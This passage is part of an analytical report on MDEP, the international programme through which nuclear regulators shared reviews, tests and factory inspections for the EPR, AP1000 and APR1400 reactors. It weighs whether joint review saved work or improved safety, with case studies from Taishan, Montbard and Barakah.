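The three regulators concluded that the NRC had been right to give credit anyway. They recommended making the panel and the vendor's statement optional, and said MDEP could delete the condition on operators' experience. They also wanted to drop the requirement to compare costs and benefits, because "it always costs less not to do the test".

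That remark is true, and it is why a regulator should examine a licensee's request closely. The panel was the only condition that would have brought in people from outside the regulator who had no stake in the answer. The NRC could reasonably do without it because it had inspectors at Sanmen and specialists to audit the records. A regulator with a small staff would have more use for a panel, and one large agency's experience is weak evidence for making it optional everywhere.

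### The vibration measurements at Taishan 1

In November 2013 Areva suggested four EPR tests that later plants might skip. They covered the vibration of the parts inside the reactor vessel, the spray that lowers the pressure, the loss of one coolant pump at 40 percent power, and an emergency cooling pump running with little water in the circuit. The EPR versions differed slightly. Areva conceded that Olkiluoto's way of controlling the water level in the steam generators would need an extra evaluation for the pump-loss test. It considered the British design's longer pipe upstream of the pumps insignificant for the vibration test.

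The vibration test came first and was the most important of the four. Workers fit temporary sensors to the parts inside the vessel, run the pumps in various combinations with no fuel in the core, and then remove the sensors. This takes time and might damage the parts.

The plan was for Olkiluoto 3 to do the test once for all the plants. It had already installed the sensors when delays there made Taishan 1 the leading plant, so Taishan had to do the test. Olkiluoto repeated it anyway, since its sensors were in place and nobody knew whether the Chinese results would arrive in time.

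In March 2017 inspectors from ONR, ASN and STUK went to Taishan to watch the test, along with staff from the NEA and the French, British and Finnish licensees. The NNSA showed the visitors how it inspected the test and what it had found. The visitors reviewed how the Chinese team prepared, ran and quality-controlled the measurements, but did not assess the technical adequacy of the test or its data. They found the arrangements adequate and saw no fundamental reason why later EPRs should not use the results, provided that each licensee justified this to its own regulator.

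Framatome, the former Areva reactor business, reported in October 2017 that the vibrations were acceptable except in the assemblies that guide the control rods, which had vibrated more than the acceptance criterion allowed. After more analysis and a comparison with a full-scale mock-up, Framatome attributed the excess vibration to the weight of the temporary sensors and concluded that assemblies without sensors would behave like those in similar reactors.

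This explanation is plausible, but it came from the company that designed the reactor, and the visiting inspectors could not have tested it because they had agreed not to judge the data. EDF planned to apply for credit at Flamanville 3 but decided to measure the guide assemblies there itself, and installed the sensors in advance. This was a sensible compromise and cost less than repeating the whole test. NNB GenCo, the company building Hinkley Point C in Britain, was also expected to apply.

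In April 2018 MDEP added practical lessons from the visit to the common position. The host regulator should find out early whether the plant's owner wants visiting regulators to sign a confidentiality agreement, and any agreement should be in English. OECD rules forbid NEA staff to sign one, and already bind them to secrecy. The hosts should send documents before the visit so that the visitors' specialists at home can read them, and should provide translators where necessary. The NEA makes the travel arrangements for regulators, and the host licensee looks after visiting licensees. The 2018 text also advises regulators to concentrate on how the plant carries out the test, as they did at Taishan.

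### Inspecting a factory together

Factories that make reactor components sell to several countries, and each country's regulator may want to inspect the same factory. MDEP's Vendor Inspection Cooperation Working Group tried to get more use out of each inspection. ("Vendor" here means the maker of a component, not the designer of the reactor.) According to NEA's *Vendor Inspection Co-operation Working Group (VICWG)*, the group also aimed to explore how far countries could harmonise their quality assurance standards. It compared these standards and identified what they had in common, but MDEP (2011) ruled out writing a new standard as "not feasible".

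MDEP's *Witnessed and Joint Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2011) covered two kinds of shared inspection, witnessed and joint. A revision in March 2014 added multinational inspections. In all three kinds, a "sponsoring" regulator organises and leads the visit. The current rules are in MDEP's *Witnessed, Joint, and Multinational Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2020).

| | Witnessed | Joint | Multinational |
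|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One regulator inspects and one or more watch | One regulator inspects with inspectors from one other | More than two regulators inspect |
| Whose rules apply | The sponsor's | The sponsor's | The sponsor's, with a scope set by the whole team and informed by the others' rules |
| What a guest does | Takes notes, attends meetings and may ask questions, but must not influence the outcome | Works as a member of the team, and the sponsor's team leader must agree to its findings | Works as a member of the team, according to its own training and practice |
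| Who follows up faults | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor for faults under its own rules, and the guest for faults that count only under the guest's rules |

The sponsor tells the company who wants to attend and, where necessary, asks its permission. If the company refuses, the guest cannot attend. When regulators have different confidentiality rules, the strictest apply.

A guest at any of these inspections gains information and more confidence in the sponsor's results, and may use what it learns to plan its own future inspections. A guest that takes part in a multinational inspection may also use the results "that are applicable to their regulations", according to MDEP's *Annual Report April 2019-June 2021* (2023). If American and British rules both require a factory to keep records in a safe place, ONR can treat a finding on this as evidence about compliance with its own rules.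 If only the American rules require it, ONR can use the finding only as background. The guest does not have to accept the sponsor's conclusion.

Witnessed inspections, in which a regulator watches, were by far the most common type at first. NRC's *MDEP Vendor Inspection Cooperation Working Group*, a set of slides, lists seven in 2011, seven in 2012 and 12 in 2013, with one joint inspection each year. From April 2019 to June 2021, which included the pandemic, there were two witnessed, one joint and two multinational inspections. However, MDEP's definitions varied slightly. An inspection in which only one other regulator takes an active part is multinational in the annual report but joint under the protocol.

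Regulators had carried out four multinational inspections by mid-2021. The NRC led the first, at Valinox Nucléaire in France in 2014. The second was at Framatome's Le Creusot plant in 2016, according to ASN, and the third was at the Spanish manufacturer ENSA in October 2019. MDEP shared its assessment of the ENSA inspection only with members of the group. ASN led the fourth, again of Framatome, remotely because of Covid-19. The inspectors examined quality management over four days in May 2021 and special manufacturing processes in June.

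Regulators also cooperated in looser ways. The NRC has reported observing an ASN inspection of a manufacturer in the United States and running another inspection in parallel with ASN. The NRC claims in its slides that manufacturers get fewer inspections because regulators share results, but the slides include no numbers to support this.

### The tube factory at Montbard

Valinox makes tubes for steam generators. From 7 to 11 July 2014, four American, two British and two French inspectors examined its factory at Montbard in Burgundy. They tried out 15 quality criteria that the working group had drawn up as common to its members, ranging from document control to safety culture.

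They found four failures to meet requirements, which MDEP's *Assessment of Multinational Vendor Inspection of Valinox Nuclear* (2015) describes:

- Valinox had no adequate place to store safety records for the tubes.
- It had not properly recorded what it did about surface flaws in the raw metal it received, and its checks on an earlier problem with heat treatment were inadequate.
- When it set the temperatures for heat treatment, it had not allowed for errors in the measuring instruments, so the metal might have been outside the specified range.
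- It had carried out an internal audit late and had not completed all of the work.

The one on heat treatment seems most important for safety, because it affects the tubes themselves. The others concern how reliably the company would notice and correct a mistake.

Inspectors from three countries found the faults, but the formal findings cited American regulations, and only the NRC followed them up. It sent its report in August 2014, and Valinox replied in October. The NRC asked for more detail in November, received it the following May, and closed the matter in August 2015, 13 months after the visit. ASN and ONR had the evidence from the visit without having to handle the correspondence.

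The working group judged that the mixed team had given the findings a broader basis. It also saw that the trial had been easy, because the common criteria were based on NQA-1, an American quality standard, so every fault fitted into an NRC report. In a country with a different framework, a team might find a fault that the lead regulator had no rule against.

Deciding who should lead the inspection was another problem. Valinox supplied the French market, but ASN would not itself have inspected a company of this kind, so it was unlikely to lead a visit to a factory in its own country. The group still suggested that the host country might sometimes lead, to deal with cultural differences. It also recommended smaller teams where possible, a briefing beforehand, and another inspector for heat treatment, because the people covering it had too much to examine.

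By 2020 MDEP had changed its approach. Under its new protocol, which cites experience from earlier multinational inspections, a team should work from the sponsor's own full inspection procedure, taking the other countries' rules into account. The sponsor's report may include a guest's observations even if they fall outside the sponsor's rules.

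## What each country still decided for itself

Each regulator could still refuse a reactor after accepting vibration test results from Taishan and sending an inspector to Montbard. It kept its own legal requirements and decided how much risk was acceptable. It also judged the site, dealt with licensees who broke the rules and answered to its own public. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *AP1000 Working Group (AP1000WG)* states that cooperation should strengthen each regulator's reviews while respecting the "sovereign rights and responsibilities" of national authorities.

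### Why the decision stayed at home

The most obvious reason countries kept their own licensing decisions is that national law assigns them to a particular body. In the US, the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to judge for itself whether a licence would endanger public health and safety. In Finland, the government grants the licence on the basis of STUK's safety assessment, so STUK could not have promised a licence to its MDEP colleagues. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, also places responsibility for safety on the state with jurisdiction over the plant. A regulator that adopted a foreign approval without examining it would probably struggle to defend its decision in court, because a judge would want the regulator's own reasons.

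Some legal conditions for a licence have nothing to do with engineering, so shared safety analysis can't help an applicant meet them. In 2012 an NRC licensing board ruled against an EPR planned at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because the French company EDF owned the applicant outright, and American law doesn't let a foreign-owned company hold a reactor licence.

Liability is another reason, which Jaczko had raised in 2007. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the plant's operator pays for the damage from an accident, usually up to a limit, and victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. That country's government may have to cover part of the rest. A foreign regulator that had wrongly approved the design would normally owe the victims nothing. This is a good argument for keeping the final decision in the country that bears the loss, but a weaker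 one for repeating all the analysis, since a country with a lot to lose should want the best evidence available, including evidence from other countries.

Countries also differ in how they involve the public. In the US, the NRC invites comments before it certifies a design, and people near a proposed plant can ask for a hearing. The UAE's licensing process had no public hearings, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011). A joint approval would have needed a procedure acceptable to both countries.

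Enforcement is national almost by definition. Inspectors from the UAE's Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) have the powers of judicial officers, and its board can impose fines or revoke a licence (Viktorsson, 2012, *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE*). Korean regulatory staff joined some of FANR's inspection teams, but as observers or consultants. By October 2012 FANR had made 46 findings that year, 19 of them at vendors, and it judged most of the 46 to have little effect on safety.

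### The AP1000 in the United States, China and Britain

The American, Chinese and British regulators each carried out a full assessment of the AP1000 and found it acceptable under their own regulations. MDEP treated these assessments as outside its terms of reference, although the working group discussed the results.

In the US, Westinghouse applied in 2007 to amend the AP1000 design that the NRC had certified in 2005. Among other changes, it wanted to build the outer shield building largely from steel plates filled with concrete. In October 2009 NRC staff told the company it had not shown that this structure would withstand earthquakes and the other loads it had to bear. Westinghouse revised the design and did more testing. Also in 2009, the NRC began to require vendors of new designs to assess the impact of a large aircraft. It certified the amended AP1000 in December 2011 and licensed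 the two Vogtle reactors two months later.

China's NNSA permitted construction at Sanmen in March 2009 and at Haiyang that September, more than two years before the NRC certified the amendment. Design changes therefore reached the Chinese plants while workers were building them. In September 2014 the working group went through eight major changes. The NNSA reviewed the final safety analysis for all four reactors and allowed them to load fuel in 2018.

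One problem with the AP1000 affected every country. If the reactor loses its normal cooling, a heat exchanger passes the core's heat to a large tank of water inside the containment. The water eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the steel shell and should run back into the tank. Engineers found that less water might return than the design assumed, which would make the tank run low sooner. The group was discussing this by September 2013, nearly two years after the NRC certified the amended design. The regulators with active reviews published a common position on Westinghouse's solution in October 2018, but a change to any plant's design still had to go through that country's regulator.

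The British review produced the best-documented changes. It began in 2007, and in December 2011 the regulators gave the design interim approval with 51 issues open. Westinghouse stopped there until it had a likely customer. In June 2014 a joint venture of Toshiba and Engie announced plans for three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria, and the assessment restarted in January 2015. Friedman, Iddings and colleagues (2016), in *AP1000 Plant United Kingdom Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Closeout Efforts*, describe what the company, their employer, changed:

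- **Spent fuel pool.** The standard pool has two regions. In one, the spacing of the racks and the neutron-absorbing material in them are enough to prevent a chain reaction. The other holds fuel more tightly and also depends on boron dissolved in the water and on how much of the fuel the reactor has used up. ONR wanted safety not to depend on staff keeping track of such things, so the British pool would have only the first kind of rack. It would hold less fuel.
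- **Remote shutdown room.** Operators go there if they have to leave the main control room. The standard design has displays and controls of the second safety class. Britain expected the highest class, and Westinghouse added a panel with four displays.
- **Backup control system.** Westinghouse added automatic signals for two cases in which the main protection system fails, a small leak and an accidental dilution of the boron during shutdown. In the second case the plant might otherwise have had to rely on an operator noticing.
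- **Lessons from Fukushima.** Watertight doors would protect the batteries against extreme floods. LED lamps in the control room would use less power, so that the batteries could also run the communication system.

Britain asked for more partly because of its "reasonably practicable" test, which a design can fail even if it meets every fixed standard. Friedman and colleagues write that the design met its safety goals without the Fukushima changes. That would normally have been enough under a fixed standard, but in Britain Westinghouse still had to consider whether it could reasonably do better.

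The other regulators knew about at least one of these concerns. In May 2011 the working group heard that ONR had identified a problem with preventing a chain reaction in the fuel pool, which was probably the same concern. Five years later the pool in the standard AP1000 still had two regions. Sharing the concern gave the other regulators a reason to look at the pool, but they could reasonably conclude that boron and careful record-keeping were good enough.

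The regulators gave their final approval on 30 March 2017, the day after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy.

### Five outcomes for the EPR

| Country | Main decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Government granted a construction licence in 2005 and an operating licence in March 2019 | Olkiluoto 3 has produced power regularly since April 2023 |
| France | Government authorised construction in April 2007, and ASN allowed fuel loading in May 2024 | Flamanville 3 joined the grid in December 2024 |
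| China | Construction began in 2009, and the NNSA allowed fuel loading at Taishan 1 in April 2018 | Taishan 1 entered commercial operation in December 2018 and Taishan 2 in September 2019 |
| UK | ONR licensed the Hinkley Point C site in November 2012 and accepted the generic design that December | Two units under construction at Hinkley Point C |
| US | Areva applied for certification in December 2007 | The NRC suspended its review in 2015 at Areva's request and never certified the design |

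None of these regulators rejected the EPR, but they used their independence to demand changes, most visibly to the control systems. Much of the difference in dates comes from construction problems and commercial decisions. Areva gave up on certification after its American projects stalled, and China finished first despite starting after Finland and France.

### How far the UAE relied on Korea

The UAE came closer than any of these countries to using another regulator's review in place of its own. In December 2009, three months after setting up FANR, it chose the Korean company KEPCO to build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah, with Shin Kori 3 and 4 in Korea as the reference plant. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the application to build the first two was "based substantially" on the safety analysis and licences for the Korean plant, though the Emirati owner, ENEC, checked the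 documents and added to them.

The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS) gave FANR its safety evaluation report on Shin Kori. For each subject, FANR could use the Korean evaluation instead of reviewing the matter in depth, provided that four conditions held. Nuclear Engineering International listed them in September 2012:

1. The documentation was complete.
2. The Korean requirements satisfied the Emirati ones.
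3. The technical basis for the Korean conclusion was clear and acceptable.
4. No change from the reference plant was likely to have a significant effect on safety.

FANR reviewed everything else independently. Viktorsson, its deputy director general, also cited site characteristics unique to the UAE and operating experience gained since the Korean approval as reasons for a fresh review.

The third condition took a lot of work, because FANR's reviewers had to follow the Korean reasoning before they could call it acceptable. They made about 1,100 requests for information from the Korean regulator, on top of 1,600 to ENEC. FANR's licence announcement mentioned almost 2,000 questions to ENEC. More than 200 people spent over 150 person-years on the 18-month review, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They wrote a 2,500-page evaluation covering 223 subjects. FANR's published summary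 didn't give the number of subjects that rested on the Korean evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much work it saved.

It's clearer what FANR did not take from Korea, because parts of the design had to change for the UAE. The Gulf is warmer than the seas around Korea, so the Emirati plant has a larger condenser and more powerful emergency diesel generators (8,700 kilowatts instead of 8,000). Its ventilation needs sand filters. The Emirati grid runs at 50 hertz instead of 60, which slows the main turbine from 1,800 to 1,500 revolutions a minute and changes the parameters of the reactor's coolant pumps. UAE rules require the plant to withstand the impact of a large airliner, so the containment has thicker walls.

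FANR also found weaknesses in the safety case. In the section on severe accidents, reviewers complained about the validation of computer codes, incomplete justifications, inconsistent data and missing information. They also judged the reference plant's figures for how equipment and its supports respond to an earthquake to be insufficient, and FANR promised to review certain valves and pipe restraints during construction. The earthquake finding supports the case for independent review, because Korea had already approved the reference plant.

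After Fukushima, FANR, the Emirati regulator, directed ENEC to assess the plant, which uses a Korean reactor design, against the specification for the European "stress tests". ENEC then proposed changes that included doubling the battery life to 16 hours and tripling the fuel stored on site to 24 hours' worth. Plant security was separate. KEPCO had no part in designing the physical protection system, and FANR sent ENEC more than 150 requests about security (Al Saadi and Winter, 2019, in *Nuclear Security*). In 2017 FANR rejected ENEC's first assessment of the plant's vulnerability to attack because necessary information was missing.

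FANR was well placed to rely on Korea. It was a new authority that had drawn heavily on IAEA standards for its regulations, so it had no decades-old national code that the Korean design might conflict with. It was also reviewing a near-copy of a plant that another regulator had recently licensed. Even so, it hired seven technical support organisations from five countries, including some that also advise the American, French, German and Finnish regulators. A poorer country might also want to rely on the vendor's home regulator but lack the money for such a thorough check.

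MDEP contributed little to this. FANR granted the construction licence on 17 July 2012, before MDEP set up its APR1400 group that August, and the exchange with KINS was a direct arrangement between the two regulators. The group could have contributed more to the operating licence, which FANR issued in February 2020, nearly five years after ENEC applied. By then FANR had reviewed a 14,000-page application, made around 2,000 further requests for information and carried out more than 185 inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

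The NRC, the third active member of the group, ran its own full certification process for the APR1400, even though the reactor descended from an American design that the NRC had already certified and Korea had been building it since 2008. The NRC received the application in 2014 and approved it in 2019, according to Le Cann's *APR-1400 WG*.

### The case for accepting each other's approvals

The industry thought this was too much repetition. Barbaud (2016), in *Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL)*, set out three steps in which regulators would share their reviews, then accept design approvals from other countries, and finally issue an international certificate. Barbaud worked for EDF and was a vice-chairman of CORDEL, the industry group that had pressed MDEP on this since 2007.

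He argued that every vendor has a standard design but must adapt it to each country's safety standards. If the standards were the same, vendors would only have to adapt the design to the site. Investors could then predict what a plant would need, in both established and new nuclear countries. He also expected plants to be safer, because operators of identical reactors can learn more from each other's experience. The safety argument is the strongest one to put to a regulator, and experience with the AP1000 supports it. Vogtle could use the Chinese test results only because its licensee could show that the plants were alike in the ways that mattered. The licensee of a British AP1000, with a different fuel pool and different backup signals, would have had more differences to explain.

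Barbaud's plan depended on countries having identical requirements. MDEP's regulators did not aim for that, and they had already said in 2009 that countries needed strong regulators of their own. Barbaud wrote that going further would require countries to align their licensing processes as well as their safety requirements. Regulators can revise their guidance, but parliaments would have to act to abolish public hearings or change what "reasonably practicable" means in British law, and there is little sign that any of them wanted to.

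The problem with the AP1000's returning water gives the regulators another argument for doing their own reviews, since countries that simply accepted the American certificate of 2011 would have accepted the mistake too. But this doesn't prove that several reviews are better at finding mistakes than one. MDEP doesn't identify who found this one, and Westinghouse's solution applied equally to every country's AP1000, so CORDEL could fairly ask why each regulator had to approve it separately.

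FANR's method lies between the two positions. It accepted foreign conclusions one subject at a time, after checking that its own requirements were met, and kept the right to reopen any of them. This is a limited form of Barbaud's second step, and it didn't require Korea and the UAE to have the same laws. But FANR still had to employ or hire people who could tell when a Korean conclusion did not apply, a need that full mutual acceptance was supposed to remove.

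According to Barbaud, CORDEL was also concerned about how MDEP would resolve generic issues once it had closed or moved its issue-specific groups. The concern was reasonable, because national requirements were most likely to converge in the groups on engineering codes and digital systems.

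## Whether joint review saved work or improved safety

Every regulator still had to reach its own decision, so MDEP could save work only within the national reviews, for example by sparing a specialist a calculation that a colleague abroad had already done. Its members say that it did save work and that their reviews also improved, but nearly all the evidence comes from them.

### What the members claim

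The most direct claim that joint review saved work came when the EPR group closed. MDEP (2021) wrote that regulators could partly rely on conclusions their colleagues had reached "without repeating all the work". According to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report*, common positions also made some additional assessment unnecessary. Neither claim comes with an example of a skipped calculation or a number of hours saved. The NEA has also written that MDEP is "recognised as an effective framework" in publications from 2017 onwards, most recently in its *MDEP Annual Report 2023-2024* (2026), but these are the programme's own publications.

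On safety, the regulators say that MDEP confirmed findings they had already made, widened the scope of some reviews and helped to identify "previously undiscovered safety issues" (NEA, *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report*, 2023). The best-documented example is the possible single failure in the EPR's control system, which Areva removed. HSE also cited the Finnish backup system in arguing against EDF and Areva, which is good evidence for another claim, that MDEP gave regulators more leverage over companies. But both cases date from 2009 and concern the same control system. The meeting records may contain others, but they are in the password-protected library.

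MDEP also had some fairly concrete effects on national rules. At its 2017 conference, a representative of VO Safety, which provides technical services to the Russian regulator, said the organisation had used the common positions on engineering codes in its internal procedures. A Chinese standards institute said the group's code comparisons had helped it write Chinese standards, a difficult task because China was building French, American and Russian designs at once.

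Other improvements came from a national review and might well have happened without MDEP. Randy Ivey of Westinghouse told the same conference that the NRC had asked "very good questions" about safety margins in the AP1000's squib valves. As a result, the company had to develop a new programme for testing the actuators and monitoring them in service.

The members' behaviour is perhaps better evidence than their praise, because taking part used staff time. They extended the programme in 2012 and again in 2015, citing its value to them. But they tended to lose interest once their own review was over. When the NRC finished certifying the APR1400 in 2019, it became an inactive member of the APR1400 group. This suggests that regulators with an open review found MDEP useful enough to justify the fairly small amount of staff time it took.

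### What it cost in staff time

The only detailed figures are the NRC's budget of 2.7 staff-years for 2008 and its request for 3.9 for 2009, plus $100,000 each year. Commissioner Merrifield, commenting on Diaz's *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage I* (2005), thought it reasonable to spend two staff-years on an idea that "could save many" more in future reviews. In 2007 Reyes told the Commission that staff expected efficiency gains in design reviews and factory inspections. He also expected the shared library and formal working groups to be much more efficient than the many bilateral contacts they would replace.

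To break even, MDEP would have had to save the NRC about 13 percent of the work on each of its reviews of the EPR, the AP1000 and the APR1400. This assumes that the NRC spent 3.9 staff-years on MDEP in each of the programme's 15 years, or nearly 60 in total, and that each review was as large as FANR's review of the first two Barakah reactors, which took over 150 person-years. The figure is only an illustration, since the NRC's effort probably varied from year to year and its reviews had a different scope from FANR's. A saving of that size is plausible, but the NRC doesn't seem to have published any count of hours saved.

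The cost is also uncertain. Reyes planned to take part only in reviews and inspections that his staff were going to carry out anyway. This was a sensible way to limit spending, but it made much of the MDEP work hard to distinguish from ordinary work. For example, an engineer who compared valve designs with Chinese colleagues was also preparing the NRC's own review.

Members said that their biggest obstacle to taking part was other regulatory work of higher priority. This casts some doubt on the claim that MDEP saved time. If an MDEP meeting had reliably saved a specialist more hours than it took, an overworked regulator would have had good reason to send one. Members seem to have seen the programme as extra work, at least in the short term. Any savings may have come later, or gone to someone other than the person who travelled.

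S.A. Bhardwaj, who chaired the Indian regulator, said at the 2017 conference that MDEP had made reviews more effective, "but not necessarily more efficient". He thought regulators would benefit more from sharing "the real review work". Liu Hua, the head of China's NNSA, similarly hoped that members could better share their tools, test facilities and review results. These friendly remarks from senior members, ten years into the programme, suggest that regulators had mostly shared information about their reviews rather than the review work itself.

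### Why it is hard to measure

There seems to be no published study comparing reviews done with and without the programme. Such a study would be difficult because MDEP covered only six designs, and the regulators who joined a group were the ones reviewing that design, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with. A review also depends on the law, how complete the vendor's application is and whether the vendor still has a customer. For example, Westinghouse's pause from 2011 to 2014 made the British AP1000 review years longer, for reasons unrelated to how well regulators cooperated.

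The NRC's review of the APR1400 took 42 months, from March 2015 to September 2018, and went through the agency's usual six phases. Korea had already licensed the reactor, and an MDEP group on it had existed since 2012. Nobody can say whether the review would have taken more or less time without the group.

Comparing earlier reviews with later ones would not settle the question either, because people get faster with practice. At the Rostov plant in Russia, the operator took 649 days to commission unit 2 but only 483 to commission unit 4, an improvement within one company in one country that it attributed to experience with earlier units. A study that only looked for faster reviews after 2006 might attribute this kind of learning to MDEP.

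Regulators could help show whether joint review saves work by recording, for each subject in a review, which foreign documents their specialists used and how many hours they spent. The NRC already charges applicants for its reviewers' time by the hour, so it has at least some of this data.

Accident statistics can't show whether the reactors became safer. The calculated frequency of core damage for an EPR is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Four EPRs running for ten years make 40 reactor-years, so the expected number of core damage accidents is:

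40 × 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one chance in 50,000. If the reactors were a hundred times more dangerous than calculated, the chance would still be about one in 500. We should expect to see no accident in either case, so the evidence for better safety has to come from particular faults that regulators found and vendors corrected.

Construction times are weak evidence about the reviews. Olkiluoto 3, Flamanville 3 and the two Vogtle reactors all ran years late, but most of the delay came after regulators had allowed construction to begin, so a quicker review beforehand could not have prevented it.

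But licensing and construction overlap when a company starts to build before it has finished the design. STUK approved the overall design of Olkiluoto's control system only in 2014, nine years after the construction licence. Ma Shihong, who managed commissioning of the control systems at Sanmen, told the 2017 conference that unit 1 had suffered from late completion of the design and from faults found during commissioning. The company had to update the design several times, which added work and delayed the schedule. Some changes also required new test methods and procedures, which could delay it further. MDEP could perhaps reduce such delays by warning the next plant about them, as Vogtle's experience suggests, but that would help the builder without shortening the regulator's review.

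### What the industry thought

Several companies gave their views at the 2017 conference, which MDEP organised and summarised:

- Norbert Nicaise of Areva thought the programme had helped regulators work together efficiently. His examples were the lessons from Fukushima and the first-plant-only tests. He wanted MDEP to promote harmonisation more actively.
- Richard Easterling of Westinghouse said it promoted standardised designs and safety, but he also noted wide differences between regulators in approach and timing.
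- Dave Watson of Hitachi said that assessments in four countries had improved the ABWR, and that MDEP had influenced the British one.

None of them gave a figure for time or money saved. They were also speaking at an invitation-only event to the regulators who would decide on their applications, so they had reason to be polite.

David Emond, who ran Areva's component factories, found it useful for several regulators to inspect a factory together instead of one after another. Areva was then checking about 9,000 manufacturing files at its Le Creusot forge, going back to 1965, for irregularities, so the forge must have had many inspectors to deal with. A joint visit saves the manufacturer time even if it saves the regulators none. Vogtle's use of the Chinese test results also mainly benefited the company, since the NRC still had to review each application.

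One criticism, unattributed in MDEP's summary, was that the programme had brought less harmonisation than expected and "more proliferation of questions from the regulators". William Magwood, the director-general of the NEA, replied that regulators by nature can't ignore a question, but that they should prioritise their questions within MDEP.

The complaint is plausible, because regulators could easily pass questions to one another. A vendor might have to answer the same question in several countries, each time for a slightly different version of the reactor. More questions can improve a review but also lengthen it, which would explain why Bhardwaj found the process more effective but not more efficient. Hitachi's Kenichi Sato, speaking for CORDEL, hoped that MDEP would issue standard design approvals within ten years. That would have reduced the number of questions, but the regulators had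 never agreed to issue such approvals.

### The damaged fuel at Taishan 1

In 2021 an operating EPR developed a problem that the regulators of the other EPRs needed to know about. A reactor's fuel consists of uranium pellets sealed in long metal tubes, called cladding. If a tube develops a hole, radioactive gases escape into the cooling water. Operators expect this to happen occasionally and have procedures for it.

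*Taishan spent three days in the spotlight* (Gallier, 2021) reports that the operators of Taishan 1 detected more of these gases some time after the first refuelling in October 2020. The news became public in June 2021 through CNN rather than a regulator. Framatome had written to the US Department of Energy on 8 June, according to the trade publication Control Global, and CNN obtained the letter. Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the CNN report says Framatome accused the NNSA of more than doubling a release limit that had originally matched French practice. The plant had supposedly reached 90 percent of the new limit by 30 May.

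This was a serious accusation, but it came from CNN's account of one company's letter. In public, Framatome's *Information related to Taishan's reactor number 1* (2021) mentioned only a "performance issue" and said that the plant was operating within its safety parameters. An American official told CNN that the plant was not yet at "crisis level", according to an AFP report on SpaceWar.

On the evening of 13 June the plant's Chinese majority owner, CGN, said that radiation levels around the site were normal, without mentioning a leak. EDF, which owns 30 percent of the company that runs the plant, said the next day that it had been told about the gases and had asked for an extraordinary board meeting at which the managers were to "present all the data", according to World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF*. The first official Chinese explanation came on 16 June,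 when the environment ministry estimated that about five fuel rods had failed (S&P Global, *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods*, 2021), out of more than 60,000 in the core.

The NNSA presented its review of the situation to MDEP's EPR group the same day, according to ASN's *Taishan EPR*. ASN had asked the Chinese to discuss it because ASN was examining EDF's application to start Flamanville 3 and wanted to know whether the problem mattered there. The group also included the Finnish, British and Indian regulators, so the NNSA could inform them all at one meeting.

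The subject was technically outside the group's remit. MDEP's Policy Group had decided in October 2020 to exclude operating experience after a reactor's first two years, and Taishan 1 had passed that point six months before the meeting. The regulators discussed it anyway and later described the lessons from Taishan's operation as very valuable. They did not publish those lessons, so outsiders can't tell what ASN or STUK learned beyond what newspapers had reported.

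The result was mixed as a test of trust. The NNSA explained a problem at one of its own plants to foreign regulators within days of the first press reports, but it isn't publicly known whether it had told the group anything earlier. If it hadn't, the other regulators may have gone months without knowing about a fault that mattered to their own reviews.

The meeting also did not produce a common view of what to do. In July EDF found from the Chinese data that the damage seemed to be continuing, and said it would have shut down such a reactor in France, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. On 30 July CGN shut down Taishan-1 after "lengthy conversations between French and Chinese technical personnel", according to NucNet's *China EPR Goes Offline For Maintenance And To Replace Damaged Fuel* (2021). These personnel seem to have been the companies' engineers, and there is no sign that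 MDEP influenced the decision. The reactor restarted on 15 August 2022, according to Nuclear News' *Taishan-1 EPR resumes operation a year after shutting down over reactor damage* (2022).

The cause may also matter for the tests that regulators had agreed to share. In November 2021 CRIIRAD (2021), a French non-governmental organisation, told ASN that a whistleblower in the nuclear industry blamed mainly abnormal vibration of the fuel assemblies. This claim is anonymous and is not the finding of an investigation. If it is right, the vibration measurements at Taishan 1 in 2017 could not have revealed the problem, because the operators made them with no fuel in the core. The measurements were valid for the parts they covered, but a regulator elsewhere might easily have thought they covered more.

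### Spreading one mistake to every country

If several regulators rely on one assessment and it is wrong, all their countries get the same fault. Jaczko came close to making this argument in 2007 when he warned about ready-made reviews. But the size of the danger depends on what the regulators share.

Suppose that three regulators review the same design, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a particular fault. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that any regulator told of the fault has it corrected. The figures are invented, but they show the difference:

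| Arrangement | Chance that a given country misses the fault | Chance that all three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviews alone and tells nobody | 20% | 0.8% |
| Each reviews and tells the others what it finds | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| One reviews and the others adopt its approval | 20% | 20% |

Sharing findings is by far the best arrangement here, because a fault remains only if all three regulators miss it. If the countries instead adopt one regulator's approval, each is no worse off than if it had worked alone, and they avoid two reviews. But a mistake in that approval affects all three countries at once.

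MDEP's groups mostly shared questions and findings. In practice the benefit was smaller than in the table, because the regulators' mistakes were not independent. The regulators all started from the same vendor's analysis, and the four EPR risk studies made the same assumption about the diesels. A regulator could also hear of a concern and reasonably decide not to act on it, as apparently happened with the AP1000's fuel pool.

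Accepting another country's test results is closer to adopting its approval. Zhang Lin of the NNSA told the 2017 conference that some commissioning tests at the Chinese AP1000s had no acceptance criteria, and that in others the criteria had changed after the test. MDEP's summary of her talk doesn't identify the tests, and there can be good reasons for such a change. But a foreign regulator that accepted a result without looking at the criteria would have accepted any weakness in them too.

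The usual reply is that each regulator still checks for itself, as the Commission ordered NRC staff to do in 2005. Commissioner Lyons, voting against Jaczko's proposal in 2007, saw no conflict between the programme and strong, technically competent national agencies. In several cases regulators did check for themselves. FANR questioned the Korean earthquake data, and ONR's inspector gave no weight to the NRC's acceptance of the squib valves.

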